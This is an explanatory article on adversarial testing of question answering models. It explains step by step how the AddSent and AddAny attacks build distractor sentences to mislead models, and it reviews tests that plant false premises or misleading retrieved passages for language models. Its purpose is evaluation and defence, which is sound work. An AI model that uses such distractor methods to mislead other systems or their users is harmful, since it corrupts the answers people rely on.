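# Trading standard accuracy for adversarial robustness, control and explanation in question answering models

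## Question answering models and the tests that fool them

Question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system answers questions written in ordinary language. Researchers usually rate these systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A system that scores well can still fail when someone rewords a question or when the source text contains a misleading sentence, and researchers have built tests for such failures since at least 2017. Developers have responded with models that are harder to mislead, easier to constrain or easier to inspect. Some of these models score lower than plain models on the ordinary benchmark, so anyone choosing one has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the improvement.

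### Extracting an answer, or writing one

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Crowdworkers read single paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and wrote 107,785 questions about them (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016). For each question, the worker highlighted the span, or stretch of the paragraph, that answers it. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that falls under gravity. A worker asked what causes precipitation to fall and highlighted the single word "gravity" as the answer.

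A model for this task receives the paragraph and the question and returns a span of the paragraph. The task is called extractive question answering because the model cannot word its own answer. In the original dataset, the paragraph always contains the answer, so a model never needs to decline. *Question Answering Survey* (2021) reports that a later version, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer.

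Generative language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, write an answer piece by piece and need not copy it from a text. They can answer from information stored in their parameters during training, or a retrieval system can first search a document collection and add the best matches to the model's input along with the question. Retrieval makes the task similar to SQuAD, since the answer should be based on a text that may contain something misleading. Free-form answers are harder to grade than spans, as Rajpurkar and colleagues noted, so many tests of language models use multiple-choice questions and measure plain accuracy.

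### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two measures, exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's span is identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

To compute F1 for one question, treat the prediction and the reference as unordered collections of words. Precision (P) is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and

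F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two answers, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", that differ only in a non-essential phrase. Suppose the longer one is the reference and a model returns the shorter. Without "the", the reference has four words. Both predicted words appear in the reference, so P = 2/2 = 1. They make up half of its words, so R = 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

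F1 can give partial credit to a wrong answer. A model that answers "Super Bowl XXXIV" when the reference is "Super Bowl XXXIII" matches two words out of three and earns 0.67. F1 and exact match can also differ widely on the same answers. Human answers on the SQuAD test set scored 86.8 F1 but only 77.0 exact match. Comparing one model's F1 with another's exact match is therefore a mistake, and an easy one to make when reading across papers.

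### Familiar, unfamiliar and hostile test data

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly split the SQuAD articles into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. The test is in-distribution because its paragraphs, though new to the model, come from the same encyclopedia as the training paragraphs, and crowdworkers wrote its questions under the same instructions. A model's standard score is its F1, exact match or accuracy on unmodified in-distribution questions.

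An out-of-distribution test differs from the training data in its source or in how its questions were collected. For a model trained on SQuAD, the *NewsQA* dataset (2016) is one example, though it wasn't designed to fool SQuAD models. Its answers are spans, as in SQuAD, but the texts are CNN news stories, and the question writers worked from headlines instead of the full text.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) defines an adversary as a function that takes an example, made up of a paragraph, a question and an answer, and returns an altered example. The altered example must stay close to the original, and a human reader must still judge its answer correct. A model's adversarial score is its average score on the altered examples, and its robustness gap is its standard score minus its adversarial score.

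### Why a shortcut earns a high score

In-distribution tests can fail to reveal that a model has learned an unintended rule. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy task in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Location was a shortcut, a cue that often gives the right answer on data like the training data without the reasoning the task's designers intended. Shape and location fit the training pictures equally well, so no test with the same arrangement could have shown which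 one the network had learned.

A program can also answer some SQuAD questions without working out how the sentences in a passage relate. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) discuss a question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The paragraph names several buildings, each with its dates in brackets. Since the question asks "when", a program can look for a date and choose the one next to "St. Kazimierz Church", 1688–1692, which is correct.

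Weissenborn and colleagues then built models around this rule. Adding one input to a simple network, to mark whether each word of the paragraph also occurs in the question, raised its score from 58.2 to 71.8 F1. When they checked their finished system's output by hand, the rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for about 35 of 55 errors. The sample was small, and they were checking their own rule. Still, the rule was behind most of the successes and most of the failures, as one would expect of a shortcut.

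*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) found that for 76.3% of SQuAD development questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF, a leading neural model of the time, scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. Given only the first four words of each question, it still scored 44.6, compared with 77.2 given the whole question. Word overlap does not explain everything BiDAF gets right, since 66.4 without its help was a respectable score for the period. But overlap is informative on this data, so a model that stops relying on it loses a useful signal in-distribution. This is one reason to expect that robustness might reduce accuracy.

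### AddSent, step by step

Jia and Liang tried to use word overlap with the question to lead models to the wrong part of the paragraph. Their main attack, AddSent, leaves the question and the original paragraph unchanged and appends one distractor sentence, which resembles the question but does not answer it. They illustrate this with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

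1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words of similar use. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The new question asks about something else, so an answer to it should not contradict the answer to the old one.
2. **Invent a fake answer of the same type.** Jia and Liang assigned a fixed fake answer to each of 26 types. For this question, whose answer is a proper noun, it is "Central Park". For a person it is always "Jeff Dean".
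3. **Turn both into a statement.** Roughly fifty hand-written grammar rules do this, and the result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Repair and filter.** Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence into acceptable English, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer. AddSent then tries every surviving version on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

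The paper's opening example shows how a distractor can change a model's answer. A paragraph about Super Bowl 50 mentions that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", an ensemble of BiDAF models answers "John Elway". AddSent then appends "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", which changes the question's 38 to 37, Super Bowl to Champ Bowl, and XXXIII to XXXIV. The jersey number has no counterpart in the question and presumably came from a crowdworker. The same ensemble now answers "Jeff Dean", although the added sentence is about a different game and doesn't mention his age.

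AddSent lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4, a robustness gap of 39 points. Human scores fell far less on the same material.

Such a drop in accuracy is evidence against the models only if the distractors leave the correct answer unchanged. Jia and Liang inspected 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The failures also seem to come from a shortcut. In 96.6% of them, across the four models they studied most closely, the model took its answer from the added sentence. The BiDAF ensemble was also more likely to stay correct under attack when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. Of the questions it still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those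 the attack caused it to miss.

AddSent returns the original example if the program finds no word to alter or if no version passes the filter. An AddSent average therefore includes some questions without a distractor, and the same model will tend to score lower in a study that counts only the altered examples.

### AddOneSent and AddAny

AddSent needs some access to the model because it tries several sentences on it. AddOneSent appends one of the approved sentences at random, without access to the model. It is a milder test, and because it does not adapt to the model, every model faces the same distractors.

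Unlike AddSent, AddAny doesn't try to produce grammatical text. It starts from ten random common words and changes them one position at a time. At each position it tries twenty other common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever most reduces the model's expected F1. This requires many queries and access to the probabilities that the model assigns to different answers. The result is gibberish full of question words. These sequences transfer to other models less well than AddSent's sentences do, so AddAny is best treated as a measure of what an attacker with close access to one model could do. AddOneSent is closer to a misleading sentence that happens to be in the text.

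Researchers still use AddSent. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), a small study, tested ELECTRA-base, a 110-million-parameter model from 2020. With ordinary SQuAD training and no defence, the model scored 85.46 exact match on SQuAD and 68.90 on AddSent.

Language models that answer from retrieved documents can encounter distractors even when no one appends them. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) mixed misleading passages into the retrieved text. On the medical dataset MedQA, the accuracy of a language model with no special defence fell from 35.09% to 24.56% with adversarial passages and to 22.81% with conflicting ones. The starting accuracy is low, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

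Irrelevance alone does not seem to be enough to mislead a model. *EXCISE* (2026) blocked the distracting sentence in medical questions, which changed the answer on 31–42% of questions, compared with 8–10% for an ordinary sentence from the case. When the distractor was instead inserted from another question and shared no content word with the answer options, blocking it changed the answer on only 10–14% of questions. AddSent uses words from the question in its distractors for much the same reason.

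### Overstability and oversensitivity

Jia and Liang call the weakness behind AddSent "overstability", meaning that the model ignores a change that alters the meaning. In their example, an overstable model treats a sentence saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 as the same as one saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) use "undersensitivity" for the same kind of failure, in which a meaningful change to the input should change the prediction but doesn't.

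Oversensitivity is the opposite fault, where a model changes its answer because of a change to the input that does not matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, asked a SQuAD model "How long is the Rhine?" and got 1,230 km. When they added a second question mark, the model answered "more than 1,050,000". Doubling the question mark turned 3% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

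Rewordings that go beyond punctuation are hard to produce safely because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) tried automatic paraphrases of whole passages, and human checkers found 15 of 50 sampled questions unanswerable afterwards. The paper left the paraphrase test out of its benchmark. Lower scores on that test would have come partly from the unanswerable questions.

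Language models have this weakness too. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions from the ARC benchmark lowered two models' accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, although some paraphrases turned wrong answers into right ones. One of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is small by current standards. *perturber* (2026) collected cases in which a doubled space, a typo or a swap of easily confused words turned a correct answer into a wrong one, even though a separate language model had rated each pair of questions equivalent in meaning. These hand-picked cases show that such flips happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

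Correcting one of these two faults can make the other worse. A model that treated every changed word as significant would withstand AddSent but fail on harmless rewordings. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little unless one specifies which kinds of changes it can handle.

### Robustness, controllability and explainability

A builder may trade accuracy for more than resistance to attack. In *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, Chen and Durrett (2020) describe a model that matches parts of the question to parts of the text. They aim for robustness, interpretability and controllability, and report that the model does worse than a standard one on ordinary SQuAD.

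Robustness means that the model keeps answering correctly when the text or the question becomes misleading or unfamiliar. Controllability means that an operator can forbid or require particular behaviour without retraining the model. For example, an operator might allow a name in the question to match only the same name in the text, which would stop "Super Bowl" from matching "Champ Bowl". Such a rule can also reduce accuracy by blocking a right answer when the text uses a nickname or an abbreviation.

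Explainability, which Chen and Durrett call interpretability, is how well a person can see which parts of the input produced the answer. An explanation is faithful if it shows what actually determined the output, which a plausible explanation constructed afterwards may not do. An explainable model can still be wrong. Chen and Durrett accept that theirs may match "Super Bowl 50" to "Champ Bowl", but an operator can see the bad match and write a rule against it.

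## Comparing standard scores with adversarial scores

A model has one standard score on SQuAD and a separate adversarial score for each attack. When Jia and Liang tested the BiDAF ensemble, it scored 80.0 F1 on ordinary questions, 52.6 under AddCommon, 46.9 under AddOneSent, 34.2 under AddSent and 2.7 under AddAny. AddCommon is a variant of AddAny that uses only common words and not the question's own. The drop from the standard score therefore ranges from 27 to 77 points, depending on the attack. The attack also affects which model scores higher. The BiDAF ensemble scored higher than an ensemble of Match-LSTM, another neural model of the period, under AddSent (34.2 to 29.4) but lower under AddAny (2.7 to 11.7).

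An evaluator therefore has to settle several things before comparing models:

1. Name the attack, and give it the same access to every model and the same number of tries.
2. Use the same questions for the standard and the adversarial score, and say whether questions that the attack left unchanged count.
3. Decide how to combine several altered versions of one question, and how to count empty or unreadable answers.
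4. Have people answer the same material under the same rules, to see how high a score one can reasonably expect.
5. Report both scores, and only then any gap or percentage calculated from them.

### Distractors chosen against one model

AddSent picks its distractors by testing them on a particular model. Researchers with a new model can rerun the attack on it or reuse the distractors that an earlier study picked against an earlier model. Reuse takes less work and tests every model on the same text, but it gives the new model an advantage because the distractors were not picked against it.

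Jia and Liang tested models on distractor sentences that AddSent had chosen against other models. The single Match-LSTM model scored 27.3 on the sentences chosen against it and 32.7 on those chosen against the single BiDAF model. BiDAF scored 34.3 on its own set and 40.3 on Match-LSTM's. Because each model scored five or six points higher on the other's set, a five-point gain by a new defence on an old AddSent set may not reflect any improvement in robustness.

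With AddAny, which model scores higher depends on which model was attacked to produce the test set. On the word sequences found by attacking Match-LSTM, that model scored 7.6 and BiDAF scored 57.1. On the sequences found by attacking BiDAF, Match-LSTM scored 58.4 and BiDAF scored 4.8. Reporting only one of these sets could make the model that was not attacked appear far more robust than the other.

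AddSent sentences chosen against one model are still harder for another model than random ones. BiDAF scores 40.3 on the set built against Match-LSTM and 45.7 on AddOneSent, so some sentences mislead models in general. But a model's score on distractors chosen against it can't be fairly compared with another model's score on reused ones. To rank models, an evaluator should either rerun the attack on each one or use a test like AddOneSent, which chooses sentences without reference to any model.

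A test's author could also create such a bias on purpose. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, tried this on 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They targeted three open language models from 2023 and 2024, one at a time, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Two standard attacks, one swapping words and one introducing typos, hurt all three models to a similar degree. The average difference in accuracy between the target and the others rarely exceeded 0.05, or about 14 questions.

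They then changed the search to keep an edit only if the target model answers wrongly and the other two still answer correctly. They report that such edits can change the models' ranking. Because the rule itself makes the target do worse, this shows only that enough edits that pass automatic checks on meaning and grammar also meet the rule to change the ranking. Still, the result gives anyone who publishes an adversarial test a good reason to name the models they used to select its questions.

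### Questions the attack leaves unchanged

The unaltered questions in an AddSent average narrow the gap between standard and adversarial scores. Suppose a model scores 80 on ordinary questions and 40 on questions with a distractor, and the attack alters nine questions in ten. If the remaining tenth is of ordinary difficulty, the mixed score is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44, so the gap is 36 points instead of 40. In general, the gap shrinks in proportion to the share of unaltered questions.

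An adversarial score can reasonably cover either the whole benchmark or only the questions the attack altered. A score on the whole benchmark, including questions the attack leaves unchanged, measures the attack's overall effect. A score on the altered questions alone measures how well the model answers when a distractor is present. The standard score must then come from the original versions of those same questions, because the questions a program can alter may be easier or harder than the rest.

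Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set because AddAny can take thousands of queries per question. With a sample of that size, an average score has a margin of error of up to about three points either way. That is negligible beside a gap of 39 points, but it makes a difference of a point or two between models weak evidence that one is better.

### The worst of several tries, and the human score

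The sixteen models average 46.6 with a randomly chosen approved sentence. The average falls to 36.4 with AddSent, which tries up to five approved sentences and uses the one that gives a model its lowest score.

Part of the drop in a worst-case score can come simply from testing several versions of each question and counting only the worst result. Suppose a reader makes a careless mistake 5% of the time, whatever the added sentence says. Over five versions of a question, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This reader's worst-case score is therefore about 77%, although no distractor misled them.

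Jia and Liang's human results show the same effect. Three crowdworkers answered each version, and the majority answer counted. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original questions, 89.2 on AddOneSent and 79.5 on AddSent, a loss of 3.4 points with a random distractor and 13.1 with the worst of several. When people answered the original question correctly but the AddSent version incorrectly, they took their answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the models. Most of the human loss on AddSent therefore seems to be ordinary error, which lowers the score because AddSent counts the worst result for each question.

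However, if these mistakes had been pure chance, five readings at 92.6% accuracy would have brought the score down to about 68, well below the actual 79.5. People presumably get the same hard questions wrong each time, and some questions had fewer than five approved sentences.

The 3.4-point loss is therefore the better estimate of how much the distractors lower human scores. On the same test, the sixteen models lost 28.8 points on average.

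Many language models generate text partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. If an attacker gets five tries at such a model, the fair baseline is the worst of five runs on the unaltered question. Comparing the worst of five attacked answers with a single ordinary answer would overstate the attack's effect.

### Four ways to express the loss

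There are several ways to summarise the difference between standard and adversarial scores. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Under attack, it gets 30 of those 80 wrong but gets 5 of the other 20 right. Its standard score is 80 and its adversarial score is 55.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 80 − 55 | 25 points |
| Relative drop | (80 − 55) / 80 | 31% |
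| Attack success rate | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Accuracy under attack, strict | (80 − 30) / 100 | 50% |

Some authors use "accuracy under attack" to mean the adversarial score, here 55%. The strict version counts only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the attack, so it excludes the five that the model got right only under attack. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strict version over all questions, but attack success only over those the model first answered correctly, so the denominator for attack success differs between models.

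The relative drop and the attack success rate are equal if the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. When they differ, as here, the attack success rate better measures how often the attack works, because it excludes questions the model already answered incorrectly.

Attack success rate, the share of a model's originally correct answers that an attack turns wrong, is a poor guide to which model to use. Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time against two models, one of which first answered 90 questions correctly and the other 50. The attack leaves them with 54 and 30 correct answers. The two rates are also measured on different questions, and the weaker model's 50 may be the easy ones. In Jia and Liang's tests, 32.7% of the questions on which the BiDAF ensemble withstood AddSent had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed. Changing one word of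 a short question can make the distractor sentence irrelevant, whereas a long question still shares many words with it. A fairer measure would count only the questions that both models first answered correctly.

Under F1, an answer can be partly right, so counting answers as correct needs a cut-off. Jia and Liang required an exact match when they sorted answers into successes and failures.

### Sixteen models under AddSent

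The table shows Jia and Liang's results for all sixteen models, ordered by gap. The last two columns are calculated from the reported scores. An ensemble combines several trained copies of a model.

| Model | Original F1 | AddSent F1 | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 54% |
| DCR | 69.3 | 37.8 | 31.5 | 45% |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 41% |
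| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 46.2 | 32.9 | 42% |
| MPCM, single | 77.0 | 40.3 | 36.7 | 48% |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 39.5 | 36.7 | 48% |
| ReasoNet, single | 78.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 50% |
| jNet | 78.6 | 37.9 | 40.7 | 52% |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 41.2 | 55% |
| Ruminating Reader | 78.8 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 53% |
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 51% |
| SEDT, single | 76.9 | 33.9 | 43.0 | 56% |
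| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 44.1 | 62% |
| SEDT, ensemble | 80.1 | 35.0 | 45.1 | 56% |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 45.8 | 57% |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 46.0 | 61% |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical baseline, has the smallest gap but also the lowest score on both tests. A model cannot lose more points than it scored on the standard test, so a weak model has an advantage on this measure. A program that always returned the first word of the paragraph would have a gap of zero under AddSent, because the distractor comes at the end.

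The gap also doesn't show how high a model's standard score was. DCR and the single Mnemonic Reader have almost the same gap, but the Mnemonic Reader scores about nine points higher on both tests.

Improving a model can widen the gap between its standard and adversarial scores. Five of the models appear both singly and as an ensemble, and each ensemble has a higher standard score and a larger gap than its single version. ReasoNet's gap grew from 38.8 to 41.7 points while its AddSent score stayed at 39.4. A buyer who ranked by gap would therefore choose the single ReasoNet model, even though the ensemble is better on ordinary questions and no worse under attack.

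Ranking models by relative drop corrects some of this, moving logistic regression from first place to tenth. But it still puts DCR (45%) ahead of the ReasoNet ensemble (51%), although the ensemble scores higher on both tests. Ranking by any ratio of the two scores can produce the same error, because a ratio doesn't show how high the scores are.

It is safer to keep both scores and discard any model that another beats on both. This leaves only three of the sixteen models: the ReasoNet ensemble and the two versions of the Mnemonic Reader, which are within a point of each other. The Mnemonic Reader ensemble scores 2.0 points lower than the ReasoNet ensemble on ordinary questions but 6.8 points higher under AddSent. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often distractors appear in use.

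Jia and Liang suggest that the Mnemonic Reader did better because one of its layers relates distant parts of the paragraph to each other, which might help the model find all the evidence for the correct answer. They didn't test this explanation. The table cannot show effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-distribution performance exceeds what its standard score predicts.

### AdversaRiskQA: an adversarial score on its own

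Tests of language models often leave out one of these steps. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models correct a falsehood in the user's question. Each of its 400 items, on health, finance or law, is a false statement introduced by "As we know" and followed by a question. The study covers GPT-5 and five open models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, all released in 2025. GPT-5-mini judged whether a reader of the response would realise that the statement was false, and the reported accuracy is the share of responses that passed. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 90–95% of a sample.

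This accuracy measure can count a correct answer as a failure. One item, which all six models failed, states that the cash-to-revenue ratio is a common measure of solvency and then asks what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. A model could explain debt-to-equity ratios perfectly and still fail because it did not object to the claim about the cash-to-revenue ratio.

Szelestey and colleagues did not run the six models on the same questions without the falsehood, so there are no standard scores to compare with the adversarial ones. They made a comparison of that kind only for Qwen3-30B, by counting the correct facts in its answers. It gave 7.70 per answer when the prompt contained a falsehood and 7.65 when it did not. These similar counts don't show that the model resisted the falsehoods, because an answer to the question about the longest bone can state many true facts about the femur without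 correcting the prompt's claim that people have 106 bones.

On this benchmark, the ranking of GPT-5 and Qwen3-Next-80B depends on how failed responses are treated. Some models sometimes returned nothing, repeated the prompt or produced stray instructions. When these responses were counted as wrong, GPT-5 averaged 90.2% and Qwen3-Next-80B 73.3%. Szelestey and colleagues then removed the 175 of 400 items on which at least one of the six models had failed in this way, and Qwen3-Next-80B led with 94.7% to GPT-5's 91.4%.

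The reversal comes mostly from 94 failed responses by Qwen3-Next-80B, while GPT-5 had none. Based on the published percentages, Qwen3-Next-80B corrected the falsehood in 291 of its 306 valid responses, or 95%, and GPT-5 did so in 359 of 400, or 90%. Qwen3-Next-80B therefore had the higher correction rate among valid responses, but GPT-5 corrected more falsehoods across all 400 questions.

Which pool is fairer depends on why the responses failed. Some failures seemed to come from a mismatch in chat format, which is partly a fault of the test software and could justify removing the item. Others occurred on questions about police powers or pregnancy, where Szelestey and colleagues suspect that safety training interfered. A real user would also have received no answer to those questions. If a model may decline to answer, evaluations should report its coverage, the share of questions it answered,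 alongside its score.

GPT-5 may also have had a small advantage, since Szelestey and colleagues used it to write many of the facts behind the questions.

### News questions with a false detail

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured both scores. They had a language model write a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages on 14 days in February 2026. Six chatbots answered the questions with web search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also exceeded 90%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%.

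For the adversarial test, Suzgun and colleagues inserted a false detail, such as a wrong person or date, into English-language questions from four days. Four of the chatbots each answered 100 of these questions. The test left out GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the questions. On the ordinary questions from the same days, the four scored between 88% and 96%. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70.0%, Gemini 3 Pro about 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46.0% and GPT-5 19.0%. GPT-5 fell 69 points from its 88% on the ordinary questions, while Grok 4 fell 26. The four models came out between July and November 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

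The two tests differ in their answer options as well as in the false detail. An ordinary question has five options, and the correct one is a fact from a news report. An altered question has a sixth option, F, with wording such as "None of the above". F is correct in the altered question that the paper prints with its answer. That question states that Jesse Jackson Jr. has died at 84 and asks for his birth name, but the person who had died was his father. GPT-5 replied that the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. is Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., but chose the option without the "Jr." and got the question wrong.

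If F ("None of the above") is always the correct choice on the altered questions, a program that always chose F would score 100% on them. The ordinary questions have no option F, so some of the gap in scores may reflect how reluctant a chatbot is to choose it. Adding F to the ordinary questions as a wrong answer would have kept the two tests alike.

The paper is also unclear about what counts as correct. Its main text accepts a response that either rejects the false premise or recovers the true fact, but a figure caption equates a correct answer with abstaining. This matters most for Grok 4, which explicitly flagged or corrected the false detail in only 59% of cases but had the highest accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues explain that its search often found the right information anyway, which makes sense only if recovering the fact counts as correct. By contrast, Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged or corrected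 the detail in 78% of cases but was correct in 46.0%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest flagging rate, 80%, so which chatbot ranks first also depends on the measure.

Changing the question format can shift accuracy by many points even without an attack. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the chatbots the same questions with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

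The ranking under attack is therefore better supported than the size of any one gap. Grok 4 outscored GPT-5 by 51 points on the same altered questions under the same rules. That difference is far too large to be chance, though some of it could come from one model choosing F more readily. The 15-point gap between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro is less certain because each model answered only 100 questions. GPT-5's score of 19.0% cannot be distinguished from the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options.

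The study has no human score because there was no time to test people on the same questions while the news was fresh. Without one, it is hard to say how many of these false details a careful reader with a search engine would have noticed.

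## Whether a stronger model removes the cost

If a robust model scores lower on the ordinary benchmark, a larger model or more training data might prevent the loss, depending on its cause. If the standard score depends on cues that an attacker can alter, even an ideal model could not keep that score under attack. A better model might avoid the loss if it comes from limited data or an imperfect training method. Researchers have argued for both explanations, mostly using image classifiers.

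### A task in which high accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The classifier must work out a label, either +1 or −1, from two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise. In their example, p is 0.95.
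- Many weak features each equal a small number η times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 around +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

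Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but it is enough to move the centre of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03. The average then points to the wrong label more than 99% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this task. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

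δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19% accuracy under attack.

The 19% comes from how the classifier treats examples in which the two kinds of features disagree. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones point to the right label. A classifier that makes mistakes on only 1% of all examples can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these. The attack reverses the weak features, so the 95% of examples in which the strong feature is right now look just like those disagreements. The classifier therefore follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, which gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

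The limit on accuracy under attack rises quickly as standard accuracy falls. It is 76% when standard accuracy is 96%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. More data or a larger model would not remove this tradeoff, because even a classifier built from the exact probabilities would need the weak features to exceed 95% standard accuracy.

### When classes are far enough apart

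Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image data differs from the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed. They prove that accuracy and robustness are compatible if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two inputs with different labels are at least a distance 2r apart, and an attacker can move an input by less than r. The attacked input is then less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right. The Tsipras task does not meet this condition, because noise makes its two classes overlap.

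Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a typical attack changes each pixel value by at most 0.031. The two closest training images with different labels differ by 0.212 at their most different pixel. Except for a few duplicate or very noisy images, images with different labels were far enough apart in all four datasets.

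The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that training will find it. The nearest-class rule requires knowing the full extent of each class, and a developer has only a sample. In CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training gave 93.81% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, gave 83.51% on clean images and 43.51% under attack. The adversarially trained network was 99.84% accurate on its training images, so it had enough capacity to fit them but generalised poorly to new ones.

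Better training recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, another of the image datasets, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With TRADES, a robust training method, dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached a standard accuracy of 96.66%, so TRADES still lowered it by about 2.6 points.

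Results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, suggest that model size can also matter. A small network scored 97.54% with the strongest setting of TRADES, compared with 99.20% after ordinary training. A larger network scored 99.59% with TRADES and 99.51% without it. Its accuracy under attack was 98.73%, five points above the small network's. TRADES therefore didn't reduce the larger network's standard accuracy, but MNIST is a very easy task.

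### A cost that comes from limited data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse even when a perfect predictor exists. The paper studies linear regression, in which a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If several sets of weights fit the training data, the paper's model uses the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

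A numerical version of their example shows how this happens. Suppose the true weights of two inputs are 1 and 0, and the original training data contains no information about either. The model sets both to 0, so the second is right by luck. If we add an example in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is wrong. If both inputs average zero and the second has a variance of 10 while the first has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

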